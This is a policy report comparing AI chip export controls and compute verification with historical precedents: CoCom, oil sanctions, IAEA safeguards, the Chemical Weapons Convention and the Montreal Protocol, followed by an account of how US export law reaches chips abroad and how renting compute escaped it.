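ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that computers were among the most important goods. Thresholds for them were hard to set, as they are for AI chips now. The members argued for ten years about which computers to deny the Soviet military before agreeing to release the less powerful ones. At the time, they reviewed their lists every four years. Epoch AI reports that chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for four years would fall behind the best chips by a factor of about 6.5.

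#### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

CoCom's best-known failure began when a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB wanted machines that could cut smoother, quieter submarine propellers. CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, nevertheless agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. In 1983 it supplied four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg provided the computers that controlled the nine-axis machines.

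King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how both companies lied to obtain licences. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its nine-axis machines were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told its own government that the computers would control less sophisticated equipment. The second set of Toshiba machines was shipped disguised as drilling machines. The nine-axis machines stood two storeys high and weighed 220 tonnes each, and specialists set up the computers inside the Leningrad factory, with a five-year service agreement to follow. Even so, the case became a public scandal only in 1987. By one account, an employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale reported it to CoCom after a failed attempt at blackmail. By another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become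 quieter.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which probably cost it over $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years. It is unclear how much the machines harmed the West. King's College London collected estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, and Marks mentions a figure of up to $8 billion.

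The licensing officials had approved a written description, and nobody checked it against the 220-tonne milling machine. An eight-chip AI server is far smaller and easier for its buyer to disguise.

#### How effective the embargo was

The year the scandal broke, a panel of the American National Academies judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Its report, which includes the chapter *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, found that the system was weakest in controlling exports to countries outside the group. Members sold listed goods to neutral or newly industrialised countries, and few checked the buyers or inspected the goods after delivery. The United States tried to make up for this by requiring its own permission for re-exports from allied countries. The allies resented the practice and didn't help to enforce it. The panel thought it was bound to fail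 anyway, because a distant authority was unlikely to deter sales that the local government couldn't. American controls on AI chips abroad depend on a similar claim of authority over goods in other countries.

The panel also thought the lists were too long. Officials in Europe and Asia told it that CoCom was trying to control more than it could enforce, which made everyone less careful. Because removing an item required unanimity, one member could keep a rule in place after the others had stopped believing in it. The panel concluded that, in practice, CoCom might be able to control only goods that few friendly countries outside the group could make.

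Other assessments are less favourable. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American diplomats' association AFSA, finds little hard evidence that the controls worked or that they failed. It cites James Noren, a former CIA economist, who wrote in 2001 that the agency had consistently doubted the controls. The United States often failed to win its allies' cooperation, and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc. *The Crumbling Embargo* (Kellman, 1985) points to the fast growth of machinery trade between the Soviet bloc and America's allies from the 1960s, and to Washington's failure in the 1980s to stop those allies from selling equipment for Soviet pipelines. Export controls also do little to prevent espionage, which caused many of the worst losses of Western technology, according to National Academies material from the same study.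 These losses included a radar that let fighters find and attack aircraft flying below them.

Marks, by contrast, argues that export controls played a critical part in winning the Cold War. As evidence, he says that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a country that resembled America in the early 1950s. Central planning could explain that just as well, so the observation doesn't show how much of the lag was due to the embargo.

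The evidence on CoCom's effects is poor partly because CoCom was secretive. Sheveleva notes in *L'URSS et le CoCom* that this secrecy discouraged research, and that a single empirical study, *Western Economic Warfare* by the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, acquired unusual authority. The study found little effect on Soviet economic or military power, but it was published in 1968 and so doesn't cover the two decades that followed. CoCom probably delayed Soviet access to particular goods, mostly those that few countries could make, without much affecting the Soviet economy as a whole.

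The end of the Cold War removed the reason for CoCom, and its members dissolved it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. It has more members than CoCom had, and Russia was among the founders, but no member can veto another's exports.

### Sanctions on Iranian and Russian oil

Modern oil sanctions work mainly through finance and insurance. From 2012 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system for handling Iranian oil payments unless their countries bought less of the oil. The European Union stopped buying the oil and forbade its insurers to cover tankers carrying it. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to roughly 1.1 million in 2013.

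Iran's oil exports recovered after the 2015 nuclear agreement eased sanctions. They fell again after the United States left the agreement in 2018, reaching a low of under half a million barrels a day, although by then the pandemic had also reduced demand. By 2024 Iran was exporting about 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly all of it to China. The main buyers there were small refiners that did little business in dollars, so American threats to their banking had little effect.

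The G7 countries and their partners wanted to reduce Russia's oil income while keeping its oil flowing, so that the world price would not rise. From 5 December 2022, they let their shipping companies, banks and insurers serve cargoes of Russian crude to other countries only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. The rule had wide reach because it applied to Western insurers, and the main group of marine liability insurers covers about nine tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. An insurer can't see what a refinery in India pays for its oil, so the rule relied on signed statements of the price passed along the chain of traders and shipowners.

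In January 2023 Urals, Russia's main export crude, averaged about $49 a barrel, more than $30 below Brent, the international benchmark. By September it averaged about $83, well above the price cap and only about $11 below Brent. Some traders reported false prices, and Russian exporters increasingly avoided Western services by using a "shadow fleet" of several hundred older tankers with obscure owners and little or no Western insurance. The early discount doesn't clearly show that the cap worked, because the European Union stopped most of its seaborne imports of Russian crude on the day the cap took effect, and Russia had to offer new buyers a lower price.

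The sanctioning governments have since tightened the rules separately. The European Union lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States did not join the 2025 cut and instead sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, in October 2025. A cap enforced through services works only while the target cannot get those services another way, and buying old tankers is much easier than building a chip factory.

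### The cases against the test

| Case | Resource and share | Whose territory | Duration | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied blockades | Seaborne imports; four-fifths of non-enemy tonnage in January 1941 | Neutral ports and shipowners | 1914–19 and 1939–45 | Large but disputed in the first war, smaller in the second |
| Combined Development Trust | Uranium; 97% of output in December 1945 | Belgian Congo, Portugal, Brazil and others | From 1944; about five years as a means of denial | At most a modest delay; Soviet test in 1949 |
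| CoCom | Listed technology; share varied by product | Mostly the members' own; weak in third countries | 1949–94 | Probable delay for some goods, never well measured |
| Sanctions on Iran | Oil; access to dollar payments and Western insurance | Foreign banks and buyers | 2012–16 and since 2018 | Exports more than halved, then partly recovered |
| Price cap on Russia | Seaborne oil; insurers of about nine tenths of world tonnage | Foreign traders and shipowners | Since December 2022 | Discount above $30 a barrel, about $11 within a year |

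The blockades come closest to meeting all the criteria. The Trust meets those for share, territory and duration, but not the one for effect. CoCom is weakest on territory, because it relied on each member to police its own firms and had little control over anyone else. The oil sanctions did measurable damage, but it shrank as the targets found other buyers and ships.

The supply of AI chips is concentrated, as the uranium supply was when the Trust seemed plausible, but this concentration is more durable. A rival can find new uranium deposits, as in Saxony, but needs many years to build an industry that makes leading chips. Huawei's separate manufacturing chain is the nearest equivalent to the Saxon mines. China, like the Soviet Union, may accept costs that a commercial producer would refuse, so a forecast based on commercial viability could again be too confident.

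AI chips also meet the panel's condition for CoCom, since few countries outside the American alliance system can make anything comparable. But the CoCom governments broadly agreed that Soviet access to advanced technology was a military threat, whereas even the United States, the leading enforcer of AI chip controls, has alternated between blocking and allowing chip sales to China.

Enforcers of shipping and oil controls have repeated chances to refuse service, because shipowners in 1941 needed British coal and insurance for each voyage and oil exporters need a tanker for each cargo. A chip can run for years after one delivery without further service from its maker, although the owner of rented chips can cut off access. Rapid growth in the world's stock of chips partly offsets this, because a rival cut off today keeps its old chips but soon holds only a small share of the total.

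China is also much less isolated now than it was under CoCom. Marks argues that CoCom was manageable largely because the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West. American trade with China grew from $5.2 billion in 1982 to $690.6 billion in 2022. An illicit shipment of servers now travels among many legal shipments, often through countries that trade heavily with both sides.

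The uranium case also shows how a supplier coalition can fail while controlling 97 per cent of supply. The remaining 3 per cent of world output could be enough for a first bomb, which needed only a few hundred tons of material. A coalition with the same share of the chip market could fail in the same way if a dangerous AI system needed only a few thousand chips.

All of these controls were meant to deny the target a resource. None of the targets accepted the limit or let the enforcer inspect its stocks, so the cases offer little guidance on a mutual limit. Nuclear safeguards and other regimes in which states have agreed to inspection are closer precedents for that.

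## International inspection regimes for nuclear material, chemicals and ozone-depleting gases

States have agreed to let foreign inspectors check their nuclear material and chemical plants, and to report how much ozone-depleting gas they make. These regimes have a good record on what states declare, but a much less consistent one on what they hide.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international ownership or management. A new authority would control uranium supplies, run the plants that could make bomb material, and license and inspect safer uses.

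The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. The group thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess its owner's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, the existence of any other plant would be a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme for keeping every new chip in a monitored facility has the same advantage.

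Baruch added that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union rejected this. It also objected that the United States would keep its few bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories while its rival still had a monopoly. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and destroying existing ones within three months, which would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it had no prospect of getting past a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

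Stalin's bomb project was well under way by then, so he might have refused any version of the plan. Historians still disagree about whether Washington expected him to accept. The argument over sequence would probably arise again over AI chips, because a freeze at current levels would preserve a large American lead.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nobody diverts material from state- and company-owned nuclear plants to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such obligation and have only volunteered some civilian sites. They include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI chips, so neither has ever accepted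 the full system.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for rivals inspecting each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the treaty. They watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the treaties the paper examines, two-party agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time.

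IAEA safeguards begin with a declaration. The state describes the design of each facility and reports how much material it holds, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves. At intervals the operator measures what is actually there, and the books should balance:

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)*

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If it measures 517 kg, the missing 3 kg could be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Inspectors check the operator's figures by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

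The agency judges discrepancies against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These timeliness goals roughly follow the time needed to turn each material into bomb parts.

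For chips, the equivalent interval would be the length of a forbidden training run. If the threshold were 10^27 operations, quarterly inspections could catch 200,000 hidden H100s before they reached it. No inspection schedule could do so if the threshold were 10^24, because those chips would reach it within hours.

Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. As long as both are intact, the last measurement remains valid and inspectors needn't repeat it. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

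The IAEA does all this with somewhat under 300 inspectors. Its safeguards cost very roughly €150 million to €200 million a year, well under 1 per cent of what Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost. In 2024 the agency carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, by its own figures. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, or just under five days per activity.

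Inspecting a country that needs closer attention costs much more. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the extra monitoring planned for Iran at €10.4 million a year, and relied on voluntary contributions for €4.6 million of it.

Coverage is also incomplete, although 191 states have safeguards agreements. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. The IAEA tightened the standard text in 2005, but some countries still use the old one, and the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. An agreement on AI chips might reasonably include a similar exemption for countries with few chips, but smugglers would then have a reason to send chips there.

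### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and through the 1980s inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying several ways to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235) in other buildings on the same site and at places inspectors had never visited. Their main method used calutrons, machines with huge electromagnets that the United States had built during the Second World War and later abandoned.

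The agency discovered the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, and twice-yearly visits might not have caught that in time.

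The IAEA inspectors' count of nuclear material at Tuwaitha had been accurate. The agency had the legal right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it inspected only sites where Iraq had declared material.

Inspectors can detect a false declaration by analysing the nuclear material itself. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA chemists analysed samples and found a mix of isotopes that suggested several operations over a few years. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council.

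These two cases led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states may choose to adopt. Those that do must also declare uranium mines, workshops that make enrichment equipment, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can identify enriched uranium in particles too small to see.

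The agency later adopted a state-level approach to planning inspections. Analysts use satellite images, trade records and a country's own declarations to work out how it could most plausibly obtain material for a bomb, and inspectors concentrate on those routes. Where a country has adopted the Protocol and the evidence is good enough, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared material. According to a European Union statement from June 2026, the agency has drawn this conclusion for 75 states, and evaluations are still open for another 63. Nearly three decades after the Protocol, the agency can give its strongest assurance for only about two fifths of the states with safeguards agreements.

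### Inspection in Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement. It also shut inspectors out of the workshops that make the centrifuges it uses to enrich uranium. Inspectors could still measure the uranium in its declared plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

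On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. An agreement signed in Cairo that September allowed inspections at many undamaged facilities, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against it. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

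By June 2026 inspectors had managed to visit only one declared site since the new attacks, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA said it could no longer determine how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It didn't even know the precise location of one declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Commercial satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

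Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access in Iran. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that IAEA chief Grossi said an interim accord between the United States and Iran required inspections. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy minister had said none were planned. Grossi said that if inspectors returned, they would first check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

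In September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month, but on 19 November they were still shut out of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Until the bombing began, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knew Iran's declared uranium stock to within a few kilograms, and the agency's board had publicly found a violation. But the agency could neither make Iran comply nor protect the sites it was inspecting. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that without inspectors, diplomacy has to rely on governments' own intelligence estimates.

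Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The argument is self-serving, since Iran's obligations continued and inspectors had complained long before the bombing. Still, other governments may conclude that a list of declared sites could be used as a list of targets, and a government deciding whether to declare its data centres would have reason to consider that risk.

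### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for its 193 members. Eight members declared stocks, totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Destruction is relatively easy to verify because inspectors don't have to keep checking an agent once it has been incinerated.

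Industry needs continuing inspection because some chemicals have both civilian and weapons uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. The treaty sorts such chemicals by risk, and companies that handle more than set amounts must declare their plants. About 5,000 plants worldwide are open to inspection, and in a normal year the OPCW visits a little over 200 of them, for one to four days each. It has only about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

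Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including undeclared ones. The accused state can't refuse, though it can shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. This right formally goes further than the IAEA's, but no state has ever used it.

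Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame politics, since states don't formally accuse a violator that a great power protects. They suggest that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. An accuser also risks having to reveal its intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused.

States have had reason to demand challenge inspections. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the substance, but didn't demand a challenge inspection. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, and UN and OPCW investigators later held its government responsible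 for a sarin attack in 2017. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that Syria had more than 100 chemical weapons sites, compared with the 27 it had declared.

### The Montreal Protocol and the missing CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country reports how much of each ozone-depleting gas it produces, imports and exports. The treaty has no standing corps of inspectors. Members have phased out about 99 per cent of the gases the treaty originally set out to eliminate. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, a fund paid for poorer countries to switch, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

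Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration in the air had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as it had before. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so they checked whether those leaks or changes in the weather could explain the slowdown. They concluded that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably because someone was making the gas again.

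The following year, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because few stations elsewhere were well placed to detect it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

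This is the clearest case here of outsiders detecting undeclared production without entering the country, though it took them about six years from the start of the rise.

### How AI chips compare

| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons and ingredients | CFC-11 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural signature | Radiation and lasting particles | Residues that fade | Stays in the air for decades | Only power use and heat, when running |
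| Countability | Bulk, with measurement error | Bulk, with measurement error | Reported tonnage | Separate items with serial numbers |
| Ease of moving | A bomb's worth is small | Hazardous cargo | Ordinary cylinders | Air freight, or remote use |
| Civilian value | High, mostly at low enrichment | None for most agents, high for ingredients | High until substitutes arrived | High, on the same chips |
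| Pace of obsolescence | Negligible | Slow | Slow | A few years |

Air measurements could expose secret CFC-11 production because the gas spreads around the world and has no natural source. Chips release nothing comparable. A running AI cluster draws power and gives off heat, but so does a data centre full of ordinary processors, and unused chips do neither. Owners can also erase the records of past calculations, so chips have no equivalent of the isotopes that exposed North Korea.

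Chips are much easier to count than nuclear material is to measure. A large reprocessing plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A count of chips can be exact, but it is harder to know that each item is a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. Inspectors can often check uranium by measuring its radiation through the container, but to check a server they have to switch it on or open it.

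A stock of chips is also bulkier than a bomb's worth of uranium. The 25 kg of uranium-235 in a significant quantity would take up less than 1.5 litres as metal, while 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers of about 130 kg each weigh some 1,600 tonnes. But a smuggler can spread the servers over many shipments and hide them in a large legal trade. Unlike uranium, chips can also be used remotely, so the user may not need to move them. A firm in Beijing, for example, can rent chips in Johor.

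The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on civilian use. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to under 5 per cent and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure how close a stock is to military use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the OPCW's industry inspectors already deal with ingredients that have both civilian and military uses. However, those inspectors can test for a banned product, while a finished AI model has no chemical composition to test. There is also no substitute for AI chips, as there was for the ozone-depleting gases controlled under the Montreal Protocol.

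Hidden AI chips lose importance as the world stock grows, whereas plutonium hidden in 1970 would still work in a bomb today. But rules for inspecting chips would also go out of date, because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. The significant quantity for plutonium, by contrast, has stayed at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. It took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every nine months, it would grow 256-fold in that time.

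If consensus fails, members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a gas the treaty already covers. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could lower its compute threshold in the same way. However, the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, and if either could block reductions, the threshold would soon be too high.

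## How American law reaches chips in other countries

American controls on AI chips rest on a claim of authority over the chips wherever they go, including many that have never been in the United States. Foreign companies comply largely because they want to keep buying American technology.

### Jurisdiction that follows the goods

The controls are part of BIS's Export Administration Regulations, which continue to apply to goods after they are sold. An export takes goods out of the United States, a re-export takes them from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes their user or their use within one foreign country. Each can require an American licence, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. A Malaysian firm that sends a server with Nvidia chips to Shenzhen is re-exporting it, and needs a licence from BIS even if neither the firm nor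 its customer is American.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a server containing them can travel from an Asian factory to an Asian customer without entering the United States. BIS covers such goods with the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American law to a foreign-made chip if the chip results directly from specified American technology or software, or if a factory made it with essential equipment that does. Almost every advanced chip meets this test, because TSMC and its competitors rely on American design software and machines. The version of the rule for AI chips applies to all destinations, according to Morrison Foerster. A covered chip also stays under American control after someone builds it into a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

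BIS can also restrict a particular buyer by putting it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company the goods specified in its entry. Huawei was already on the list when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to a rule published by BIS. Buyers can evade the list by setting up new companies faster than the committee can discover them.

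Some of the prohibitions apply only if the seller knows about a forbidden user or use. To stop sellers from avoiding that knowledge by not asking, BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. It also publishes "red flags" that a seller must resolve before shipping, such as a customer with no background in computing or delivery to a freight company's address. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. However, American prosecutors can't arrest a dealer in Kuala Lumpur, so the threat works best on companies with staff, property or suppliers in the United States.

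### The 2020 rule against Huawei

The first large test of the foreign direct product rule involved Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make chips that Huawei designed, because those chips weren't American goods. In May 2020 BIS extended American jurisdiction to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American software or equipment. Huawei could still have bought another company's standard chips, so in August BIS extended the rule to chips of any design, if they were made using American technology and Huawei was a party to the transaction. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the following month.

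Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, from 891 billion yuan to 637 billion. Sales in its consumer business, mostly phones, roughly halved. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which Huawei sold because of the shortage of components. The United States had licensed many of Huawei's suppliers to keep selling it less sensitive goods, so a complete cut-off might have done more damage.

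The rule also applied to an American company's operations abroad. Seagate, a hard drive maker, kept supplying Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, because it took the view that the rule didn't cover its foreign-made drives. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. BIS could enforce the rule without intercepting any drives because Seagate had too much business in the United States to ignore the penalty.

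Huawei took several years to recover. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. The 2020 rule led TSMC to give up one of its biggest customers, which is strong evidence that American law can change a large foreign manufacturer's behaviour almost at once. But the rule did not cut Huawei off from advanced chips permanently, and it helped push the company towards its separate manufacturing chain.

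### From the first AI chip controls to the H200 licences

The AI chip controls began on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that they covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and certain uses in supercomputers and chipmaking. A chip was covered only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing speed but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed limit and based the controls on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to around 40 countries, and to companies anywhere whose parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit below the new limits.

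In December 2024 BIS added two more foreign direct product rules, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes as part of an effort to delay China's advanced AI and its chip industry. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment in the same package. Japan and the Netherlands obtained exemptions from the equipment rules because they had comparable controls, but South Korea, the main source of the memory, did not get an equivalent exemption. The United States could therefore use such rules to pressure allies as well as China.

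The Biden administration's last major rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and most others faced national limits of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with more available to approved data-centre operators. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the rule would keep the technology from moving offshore and that the rest of the world would build its AI on American technology.

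Industry and allied governments protested. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the favoured group, and the European Commission objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration abandoned the rule, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The earlier controls stayed in force. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS issued guidance the same day on diversion and on the use of chips to train AI models.

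President Trump then relaxed the controls on direct sales to China. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200 there if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for such sales would be refused with a case-by-case review. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers. The buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

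From December 2025 to May 2026, the United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. If all of these were H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s, they would equal about four fifths of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. But approved chips are not necessarily shipped. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, and by its November 2026 earnings call it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland.

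### Why renting escaped the controls

The October 2023 rule required a licence to ship chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. A data centre in Johor could reasonably say that it was buying chips for itself. If it then rented them to a firm in Beijing, the chips stayed where the licence allowed, and the firm received only the results of its calculations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised cloud companies that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the provider didn't ship the user any goods, software or technology.

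As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably account for some of those imports, but a Chinese company had little need to smuggle chips when it could do the work on rented ones, apparently legally.

Nobody keeps a public register of rented compute, so the evidence on its scale comes from individual deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 chips, for use by the Shanghai firm INF Tech. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through another company. By rated speed, those chips would equal about 82,000 H100s. Megaspeed,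 a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At the H100's release price of $34,000, $4.8 billion would buy about 140,000 H100s.

If Chinese customers used all of the capacity in these three cases, they would have rented well over 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Chinese companies openly owned. This estimate is rough because some of the chips may have served other customers, and other providers also rent to Chinese firms. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity in November 2026, before an expected American rule could stop them.

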